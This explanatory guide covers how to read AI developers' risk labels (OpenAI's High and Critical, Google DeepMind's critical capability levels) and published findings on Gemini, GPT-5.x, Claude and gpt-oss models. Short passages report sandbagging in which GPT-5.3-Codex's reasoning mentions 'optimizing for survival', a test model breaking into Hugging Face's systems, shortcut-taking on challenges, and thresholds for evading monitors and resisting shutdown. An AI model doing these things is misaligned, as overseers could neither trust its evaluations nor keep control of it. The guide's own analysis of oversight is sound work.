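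| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up in progress |

OpenAI would count the speed-up in the last row if a model caused a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Its example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, "sped up to just 4 weeks", which implies about 20 weeks at the ordinary pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator because it could confirm the speed-up only after months of it. The leading indicator would be a superhuman research agent.

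Two of the High thresholds use baselines from fixed years. Help with a weapon is judged against the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research against OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. A model therefore does not drop below High when rival models become just as helpful.

OpenAI also moved some of the thresholds between 2023 and 2025. In biology, it originally rated a model Critical if it could help "anyone" create a known CBRN threat, and High if people needed basic training first. OpenAI removed the "anyone" test in 2025, so a model that could guide somebody with no scientific background through making a known chemical weapon would have been Critical under the old definition but could be only High under the new one. The old High level also included models that enabled an expert to develop a new threat, however dangerous. Now a model meets the new-threat test only if the threat is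 highly dangerous, and it is then rated Critical.

In cybersecurity, one of the tests for Critical became easier to meet. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's changelog lists only the key changes and mentions neither of these. Comparing Critical findings under the two versions is therefore unreliable in both areas, and would mislead in opposite directions.

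OpenAI doesn't assign a level to every danger. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument unpersuasive. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI, and he cites the old critical definition to show how serious the danger could be. The model that scored high in persuasion in OpenAI's 2023 scenario would get no persuasion label today.

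OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "Research Category", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. It says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI also created two Research Categories from its old autonomy category, one for a model acting for long periods without direction and one for a model surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown. Readers therefore can't infer anything about a model's abilities in these three areas from the absence of a High label.

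### Two reports and a decision

The Capabilities Report continues only the pre-mitigation half of the Scorecard, although OpenAI described it in the 2025 post as the Scorecard's new name. OpenAI now covers its protections in a separate Safeguards Report, so a model's High rating doesn't depend on them.

Suppose Heron's developer follows OpenAI's process and, based on the test results from Section 1, classifies Heron as High in biology. The developer may already have begun work on safeguards, because OpenAI starts that work once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. New protections around an OpenAI product therefore don't prove that OpenAI has classified the model as High.

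For the Safeguards Report, staff choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what result it must achieve. If the worry is that a terrorist will ask Heron why an experiment failed, staff might measure how much effort expert attackers need to get an answer, or how long it takes to block a new jailbreak. Staff must also record any notable gaps in the evidence.

The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the model's capability, the kinds of harm that could follow, the evidence for the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI gives it three options at this point:

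- It can be confident that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
- It can find them insufficient and suggest stronger safeguards or a different kind of deployment, such as a release to vetted laboratories only.

Heron is High in all three cases and stays High whatever the company's leadership decides. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results in each tracked area and the reasoning for its decision. For models past the High threshold, it also promises information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this material. A reader who sees "High" in a headline can therefore look for an account of the protections in what OpenAI publishes, since the label itself doesn't describe them.

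The protections required for a label can also change while the label stays the same. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Two models rated High in biology and released a year apart could have different levels of protection for this reason alone.

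### Model, system or deployment?

OpenAI is inconsistent about what crosses a threshold. It describes most thresholds as things "the model" can do, but attaches the safeguard requirements to "covered systems", a term it never defines. It then explains the warning scores as indicating that "a deployment may have reached a capability threshold". Its examples of "covered deployments" are also mixed, and include every frontier model it plans to release, major agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its employees use, and significant changes to the conditions under which an existing model is available.

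This matters because models and products often change separately. Without changing Heron's weights, the developer could do any of the following.

Heron could gain the ability to order laboratory supplies online. OpenAI's biology testing already includes whether a system can order materials over the internet. If testers gave Heron such tools the first time, the capability finding stands. The developer still has to revise the Safeguards Report to cover the orders Heron places as well as the answers it gives.

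If customers can retrain Heron, they might train away the refusals that the Safeguards Report relied on. Heron is still High, but the argument for releasing it has lost a main support.

Publishing a model's weights can change even the capability finding. OpenAI wants its tests to match the access it expects to give. For example, testers should retrain a model themselves if the company will release the weights. Suppose a smaller model, Plover, scores 62 on the biology tests in the form customers would use on the developer's website, and 74 after testers give it extra training in biology. If the warning score is 70, Plover would fall below it as a hosted product and above it as a download, even though both start from the same weights. "Not High" can therefore depend on a release plan, although the threshold is supposed to describe the model.

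Better techniques can have a similar effect without any change to the product. In a second scenario from 2023, OpenAI imagined that its testers discovered a much more effective way of prompting and then forecast that a model still in training would reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. The 2025 version has no fixed schedule for repeating old tests, but OpenAI commits to following new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed".

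OpenAI applies the framework again if a significant change makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", so not every product change triggers a new assessment. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", so the public might not hear about a smaller change that the group considered and allowed. If a model was below High, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a compressed or retrained version of it, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in capability.

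Someone who reads that a product "runs on a model OpenAI rated below High" should ask when OpenAI gave that rating and what kind of access it had in mind.

### A second scale: Tiers 1 to 3

OpenAI now has another set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets legal requirements, including California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. When announcing it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the two frameworks coexist.

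For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 uses nearly the same wording as High, and Tier 3 nearly the same as Critical. Tier 1 covers much of what OpenAI used to call low and medium. For biological and chemical weapons, it ranges from models barely more useful than a search engine to models that give experts minor help.

Other categories do not match. Manipulation is a risk category again, but its tiers are not settled. Under "loss of control", a Tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert human on long, complex tasks and can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The High threshold for self-improvement does not require evasion, so a model could meet it without being Tier 2 for loss of control.

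OpenAI is more explicit here about changes to the products around a model. For models under the EU's rules, it will update its report if new uses or integrations into its systems materially increase risk and undermine its basis for accepting that risk. It lists this example separately from changes in the model's capabilities.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that a document dating mostly from December 2023 no longer fitted the systems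 it was building. However, the thresholds for the labels and the release rule now in force come from the April 2025 revision.

OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite by 1 December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page shows no new framework among its entries from 7 October to 9 November, and later announcements describe practices and proposals rather than a replacement. For now, the April 2025 definitions are the ones to use. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, placed Astra at Critical under the existing framework.

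OpenAI's practice now goes beyond what its published levels require. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, internal use by employees, and external release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it has. The 2025 table, by contrast, requires misuse safeguards for a model that is High in biology only before external deployment. Readers still can't tell from "High" which stage a model has reached.

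At the end of November, OpenAI also proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggested setting shared benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. A perplexity score measures general ability and can't by itself show whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Passing one of these proposed thresholds would therefore not mean that OpenAI had found a model High or Critical.

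## Reading Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's risk label is the critical capability level (CCL). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines CCLs as the capability levels at which, "absent mitigation measures", a model or system may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A CCL is a capability threshold and doesn't refer to safeguards.

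A CCL describes the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures". Suppose the invented model Heron reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Heron could then be dangerous if someone stole its weights or used it without filters. That doesn't mean the public version, with its filters on, is dangerous. The filters also don't bring Heron back below the CCL, just as they wouldn't bring a model below OpenAI's "High" level. Google DeepMind assesses "inherent risk" before it counts safeguards and "residual risk" afterwards.

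When Google DeepMind reports that a model has not reached a CCL, the finding also describes the model without its safeguards, so it is a mistake to credit the safeguards for that result.

### How the definitions changed

Google DeepMind has published four versions of the framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It made its main Gemini findings under versions 2.0 and 3.0, and rewrote the most important CCLs between the two. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) quotes the older definitions, and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) contains the newer ones, which version 3.1 keeps. "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives compared with having no generative AI.

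| Area | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, and so substantially increases their ability to cause a mass casualty event | Helps low- to medium-resourced actors in "reference scenarios", adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyber uplift | Significantly assists high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost by a factor of ten or more | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
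| Speeding up AI research | Can accelerate AI progress, or has done so, substantially beyond 2020–2024 rates (for example, to double) | Has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose Heron raises a small group's chance of completing an attack from 1% to 3%. If the attack would kill 10,000 people, Heron adds 200 expected deaths per attempt. If it would kill 50, Heron adds one. Heron helps the same amount in both cases, but only the first looks like a candidate for "severe scale". The company gives no figure for how much harm counts as severe.

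Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say the new definitions were sharpened to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. The new wording is closer to what the public cares about but harder to check. Under the old wording, an outsider could at least argue about whether a model makes an attack ten times cheaper.

In the AI research row, a model met the version 2.0 definition if it could double the pace of progress, even if nobody had used it for research. The current definition requires the acceleration to have happened. A separate CCL covers the ability to automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

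All five CCLs in version 3.1 are called "level 1", and there is no level 2, so readers cannot tell from the number how dangerous a model is.

### Four statements that sound alike

Readers often treat the following statements as versions of the same news.

| Statement | What it means | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The model reached an alert threshold | A model may reach the CCL before the next round of full testing | Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
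| The model reached a tracked capability level | Without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of significant, but not severe, harm | An assessment of residual risk, which the company must find acceptable before external release |
| The model reached a CCL | Without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | The same assessment, plus a safety case (a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough) and a recommended security level |
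| The company approved the mitigation plan | The responsible body inside Google judged the residual risk of a particular deployment acceptable | That deployment can go ahead |

An **alert threshold** gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches a CCL. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 100 on some test, the alert threshold is 70, and scores rise by about 20 points between rounds of testing. If a model scores 69, the next should score about 89, which is still below the CCL. But if progress speeds up to 40 points a round, the next model could reach 109 before anyone runs the full tests again. Google DeepMind would then have to test more often or lower the alert threshold.

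Crossing an alert threshold doesn't always lead to new safeguards. If Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, its response plan may include changing the alert threshold. Statements made a year apart that a model "reached the alert threshold" may therefore refer to different amounts of capability.

**Tracked capability levels** (TCLs) are new in version 3.1. Both TCLs and alert thresholds can lie below a CCL, but reaching an alert threshold means a model may soon be capable of severe harm, while reaching a TCL means it can already do lesser harm. There are only two TCLs, and one covers help with CBRN attacks that could do significant harm. The other, "stealth and situational awareness", covers a model that can get around basic oversight and use details of its own setting well enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly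 undermining human control.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the framework, objects that the framework never explains how "significant" differs from "severe" in practice. It also finds the stealth definition vague, since the framework doesn't indicate which tests would show whether a model meets it. Both complaints seem fair. The difference between "significant" and "severe" is all that separates the CBRN TCL from the CBRN CCL.

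The stealth TCL is almost word for word the same as "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1", a CCL in version 3.0. The obligations increased, although the new name sounds less serious. In version 3.0, the level was "illustrative only" and had no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. A model that reaches the TCL now gets periodic assessments of its residual risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google.

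The **approval of a mitigation plan** concerns a deployment. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what other public models can do. If a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk, so approval doesn't prove that the safeguards are strong.

For misuse, the framework requires this judgement only before external deployment. For the two AI research CCLs and the stealth TCL, the framework also requires it before high-risk internal deployment, such as using a model to build Google's security infrastructure. Version 3.0 applied the internal rule to "large scale" deployments, but the rule now depends on what employees use the model for.

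A small release to trusted testers may go ahead without the usual capability assessment if the responsible body decides the remaining risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a TCL or CCL. Some outsiders may then be using a model that has no capability finding.

If a model reaches no TCL or CCL, the framework treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. Google DeepMind may still add safeguards, but it doesn't need a safety case.

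### The recommended security levels

Each CCL comes with a recommended level of security against theft of the model weights. These security levels are numbered on RAND's scale, which is unrelated to the "1" in "uplift level 1".

Version 3.0 recommended security level 2 for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs. Version 3.1 raised this to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government to RAND's second level. These may include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats, and a round-the-clock search for intruders. The recommended level is 3 for accelerating AI research and 4 for automating it. The TCLs have no recommended security level.

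Google DeepMind explains why it goes no higher than security level 2+ for misuse. It says the actors who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to mount a serious attempt to steal it. States might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but the company thinks automated defences and social adaptation make higher security hard to justify. The CBRN argument is weakened by the fact that a more capable thief could publish the weights, giving those actors access to the model.

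These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind can accept less security for its own models if it judges that adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same level. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. "This CCL calls for level 2+" therefore describes the framework, and readers need a separate statement to learn what protects a given model.

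### The findings on Gemini, in order

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics said this broke the company's public commitments (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. Later documents record that the early warning alert threshold for cyber uplift "was originally reached by Gemini 2.5 Pro". In November, the company added that it had "confirmed that the CCL was not met".

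**Gemini 2.5 Deep Think**, which works on several lines of reasoning in parallel, came out on 1 August 2025. It also met the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. On a set of hacking tests called the key skills benchmark, it solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional.

The CBRN result was less clear. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated that, in some parts, it gave substantially more help than searching the web. Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the alert threshold, mainly because of this assessment and the model's general capabilities. For the CCL itself, the company wrote "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached; proactive mitigations in place".

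The company then acted as though Deep Think might have reached the CBRN CCL. It ran the capability tests without the safeguards it later put in place, wrote a safety case based on those safeguards, and had its Responsibility and Safety Council review the case before launch. It also reported that its security already matched RAND's level 2, which version 2.0 required for that CCL. Deep Think therefore had a reviewed mitigation plan even though nobody had found that it reached a CCL. Three months later, Google DeepMind announced that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met".

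Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) found that the model "did not reach any of our FSF CCLs" and deemed it acceptable for deployment. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard key skills challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The results table reads "Alert threshold met".

A challenge counted as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would have a 53% chance of passing (1 − 0.99^75). The model took unintended shortcuts on two of the 11 challenges counted as solved. The company included them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. The newest model also had better tools than its predecessors, including web search, so the increase from 6 to 11 isn't purely a measure of improvement in the model.

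Google DeepMind based its "not reached" finding on a harder set of 13 challenges, each a simulated attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. The company called these results preliminary, but a score of zero is better evidence than a near-perfect score on a test that had become too easy for the model.

The company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached in August. Google DeepMind was now using version 3.0 of its framework, which it considers "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", so the result doesn't show that the newer model knew less. Gemini 3 Pro had improved notably on questions about cloning DNA and showed no significant change on troubleshooting virology experiments. The company kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

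It also described a designation for unclear cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and said it would apply mitigations accordingly. A headline that shortened this to "at the CCL" would leave out the uncertainty.

**Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports another increase in cyber capabilities. Like Gemini 3 Pro, the model passed the alert threshold but didn't offer attackers enough help to meet the critical capability level. The company published no challenge scores this time. It also found that the Deep Think mode performed considerably worse at cyber tasks than the ordinary model, after accounting for the computing power used.

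According to November's CBRN entry, Gemini 3 Pro gave "accurate and occasionally actionable" information. Gemini 3.1 Pro can give "highly accurate and actionable" information, according to the newer entry. Despite this increase in ability, both entries end with "CCL not reached", because the newer model still failed to give sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages.

The other results moved in a similar way:

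- In AI research, its average score on a set of engineering tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, on a scale normalised against a human-written solution. In one task it cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, where the human solution took 94. The average was still below the alert threshold.
- In manipulation, its strongest measured effect on people's beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with material that involved no AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.
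- In situational awareness, it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its results elsewhere were too uneven to reach the alert threshold.

### What the Gemini 3.1 Pro card supports

Someone who wants to describe Gemini 3.1 Pro accurately can write the following from its card.

| | The card supports | The card doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
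| The model | In February 2026, Google DeepMind found that it had reached the cyber alert threshold but no CCL | "It has reached a critical level for hacking", or "it can't help hackers" |
| Its safeguards | The company continues to deploy mitigations for cyber and CBRN | "Its safeguards keep it below the CCL", or "it has Security Level 2+" |
| Its release | Google made it available through the Gemini app, its developer services and several other products | "Google approved a safety case for it" |

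The finding about the model applies to version 3.0 because version 3.1 came out two months later, so the card contains no finding on TCLs. A reader can infer something about stealth, since the company found that the model had not reached the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which is nearly identical to the new TCL. A reader can't make a similar inference about the CBRN TCL, which concerns a lower level of harm, because a model that is not capable of severe harm may still be capable of significant harm.

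"Reached the cyber alert threshold" has also become less informative. Every model in this sequence since Gemini 2.5 Pro has met a cyber alert threshold, so the phrase no longer distinguishes a model that has just crossed it from one that is nearly at the CCL. The company's judgement that a model is below the CCL is now more useful, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the company published that judgement without the scores.

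On **safeguards**, the Gemini 3.1 Pro card mostly refers readers to the documents for Gemini 3 Pro. These describe filters on what users ask, training to refuse harmful requests, and continual attempts by internal and external teams to break the protections. Google DeepMind assessed that Gemini 3 Pro's cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed", but didn't say by how much. It also described its protections against theft without naming a security level. The small percentage changes in "safety" on the Gemini 3.1 Pro card come from automated tests of ordinary content policies, so they don't show whether a determined attacker could get past the cyber safeguards.

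Google DeepMind didn't need a safety case to release Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 3.0, because it had found that the model reached no CCL. The Gemini 3 Pro report says that Google reviewed and approved that model's launch through its internal processes. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has no equivalent sentence, so readers can tell that Google released the model and that the finding satisfied the framework's rule, but not who approved the release or what they considered.

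None of this carries over to Gemini 4 Argon. Readers can look for its findings in its own model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists as updated on 13 October 2026. The framework requires a capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, apart from small trusted releases, and since April 2026 the assessment has covered TCLs as well as CCLs. A later version of an existing model needs a new full assessment only if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, describes one such version, based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. A new name on a Gemini model therefore doesn't always mean a new finding.

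## Judging how firm a capability finding is

A published capability finding is often less definite than a yes or no. A developer may write that a model has not reached a threshold, that the developer can't rule out that the model has reached it, that the developer is treating the model as though it has, or that the model has reached it. The table orders these statements by how much they commit the developer to, using an invented model, Heron, and its Level 3 biology threshold.

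| What the developer writes | What that commits it to | How readers can misread it |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron has not reached Level 3" | A claim that Heron lacks the ability, so the Level 3 protections aren't required | Heron is no use to someone who wants a weapon |
| "We cannot rule out that Heron has reached Level 3" | A claim that the evidence so far doesn't settle the matter | Heron probably has the ability |
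| "We are treating Heron as Level 3" | The Level 3 protections, without a claim that Heron has the ability | Heron has reached Level 3 |
| "Heron has reached Level 3" | The claim and the protections | Anyone with an account can get this help from Heron |

"Not reached" can describe a model that is far below a threshold or one just short of it. In November 2025, OpenAI described its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It made the same finding for GPT-5.2-Codex, but treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026. A developer with better evidence can make a stronger claim, as OpenAI did when it wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's results on AI self-improvement allowed it to "rule out High" in that area.

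"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, which can change within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

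This evidence is unusually direct, because the testers saw the model find and exploit unknown flaws, which is the ability the threshold concerns. But the threshold requires this in "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so the finding still took some judgement. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, and findings in biology are usually less firm.

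### Models treated as over a threshold

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some indirect tests of help with weapons, and some outside testers thought it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. According to the system card, as quoted by The Stack, testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a bioweapon, but Opus 4 also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable model in the same release, at ASL-2.

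Anthropic had partly made the decision before it had these results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it had to use them, and to start finding their faults. Opus 4 might therefore have carried the ASL-3 label even with lower scores.

Anthropic presented the protections for Opus 4 as a case where its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution". But Opus 4 was already covered by Anthropic's rule for models that it couldn't show to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The protections therefore look more like something the rule required because evidence was missing than something Anthropic chose to add.

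The distinction confused at least one commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that "reached ASL-3" differed from one treated as if it had. One practical difference is that Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It would not have had that reason to change them if it had already found that the model passed.

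As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and gpt-5-thinking (August 2025) as High capability in biology. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That model is the slower, reasoning part of the GPT-5 product, which also included a faster model, gpt-5-main, and software that chose between them. Writing "GPT-5 reached High" therefore presents a precaution as a finding and applies it to the whole product.

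In February 2026, **GPT-5.3-Codex** became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the company published much more of its reasoning. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI matched each skill to a benchmark. It considers good results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass them all.

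GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. One route to High requires attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but these networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a well-protected target.

Scores on the other two benchmarks changed little. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on hacking competition problems and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications that OpenAI uses to measure consistency. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so if the newer model's higher rating depended on that benchmark, it depended on about three more successful attempts out of 102.

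Irregular, an outside security company, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on attacks with several stages and realistic constraints, and the model didn't solve any of them. OpenAI reported this result and kept the designation. That is consistent, because failing one hard test doesn't rule out the ability. But it also means that a developer can keep a "cannot rule out" designation despite quite strong evidence against the capability.

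Public statements did not always convey this uncertainty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted his post alongside the company's more careful statement. The Decoder called the designation a "High" risk rating, though it mentioned that this was precautionary. OpenAI had made the same mistake in the card by describing the model as "High risk" in biology, when its framework uses High for a capability.

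Later descriptions are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with "mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity", which doesn't establish whether OpenAI found that the model had that capability. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". That phrase doesn't show whether OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol was High or was still treating it as High as a precaution.

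### Which version the testers used

A "not reached" finding can be wrong if elicitation was weak. If the tested version is one that few people can get, a "reached" finding may be right about the model but misleading about the product.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, or gave a deliberately limited answer, 30% of the time. OpenAI therefore counts such responses as successes when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. It would ordinarily score 60, but under OpenAI's rule it would score 90. Its real ability is probably somewhere in between, since it would have got some of the refused questions wrong.

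Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

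A model's score also depends on the software it runs in. On Irregular's simpler network attack tests, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged a success rate of 86%, while the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, scored 100%. Irregular ran the older model in its own software and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex program, where runs often stopped early or ended in a request for hints, and the testers had to restart the model. The gap may be due to the software as much as the models.

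Developers sometimes find out after testing a model that they didn't try hard enough to draw out its capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

Readers could make the opposite mistake with Astra, whose published cyber results don't show what an ordinary customer could get it to do. OpenAI noted that the results "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue is a programme through which OpenAI planned to give more people access for defensive security work. Using the less restricted version still makes sense for a capability finding.

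### Testing a model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can retrain it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Other developers had often measured how frequently the released version of an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after retraining.

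The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory protocols, among other tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

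The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols. The cyber training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. Without hints, no version completed any of the simulated network attacks.

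Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had already found to be below High in both areas. In their own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It scored below o3 on all the cyber tests. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss at its most dangerous is weaker than o3, gpt-oss should be below High too. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

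This argument assumes that the earlier finding about o3 was right. It also leaves little room for error in biology, because the retrained model and o3 performed about equally on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The "worst case" in the title is only the worst that one team achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets, better software or restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more capable model.

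"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" also examines how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open models, and concludes that it would add little. If this comparison is wrong, it probably overestimates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models and so underestimated what they could do. The paper warns, however, that a series of open releases could gradually bring everyone to High or Critical capability even if no single release added much. Developers can do little to correct a mistake after they publish the weights, so a "not reached" finding for an open model needs more evidence than one for a model they can still restrict.

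### Why help for novices is hard to measure

The High threshold in biology and Anthropic's equivalent both concern uplift for novices, but most tests measure the model alone, and their results are inconsistent. GPT-5.3-Codex beat the median expert on questions about failed virology experiments but did worse than the median expert at correcting common laboratory protocols. After Anthropic activated ASL-3, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined whether such tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs make bioweapons.

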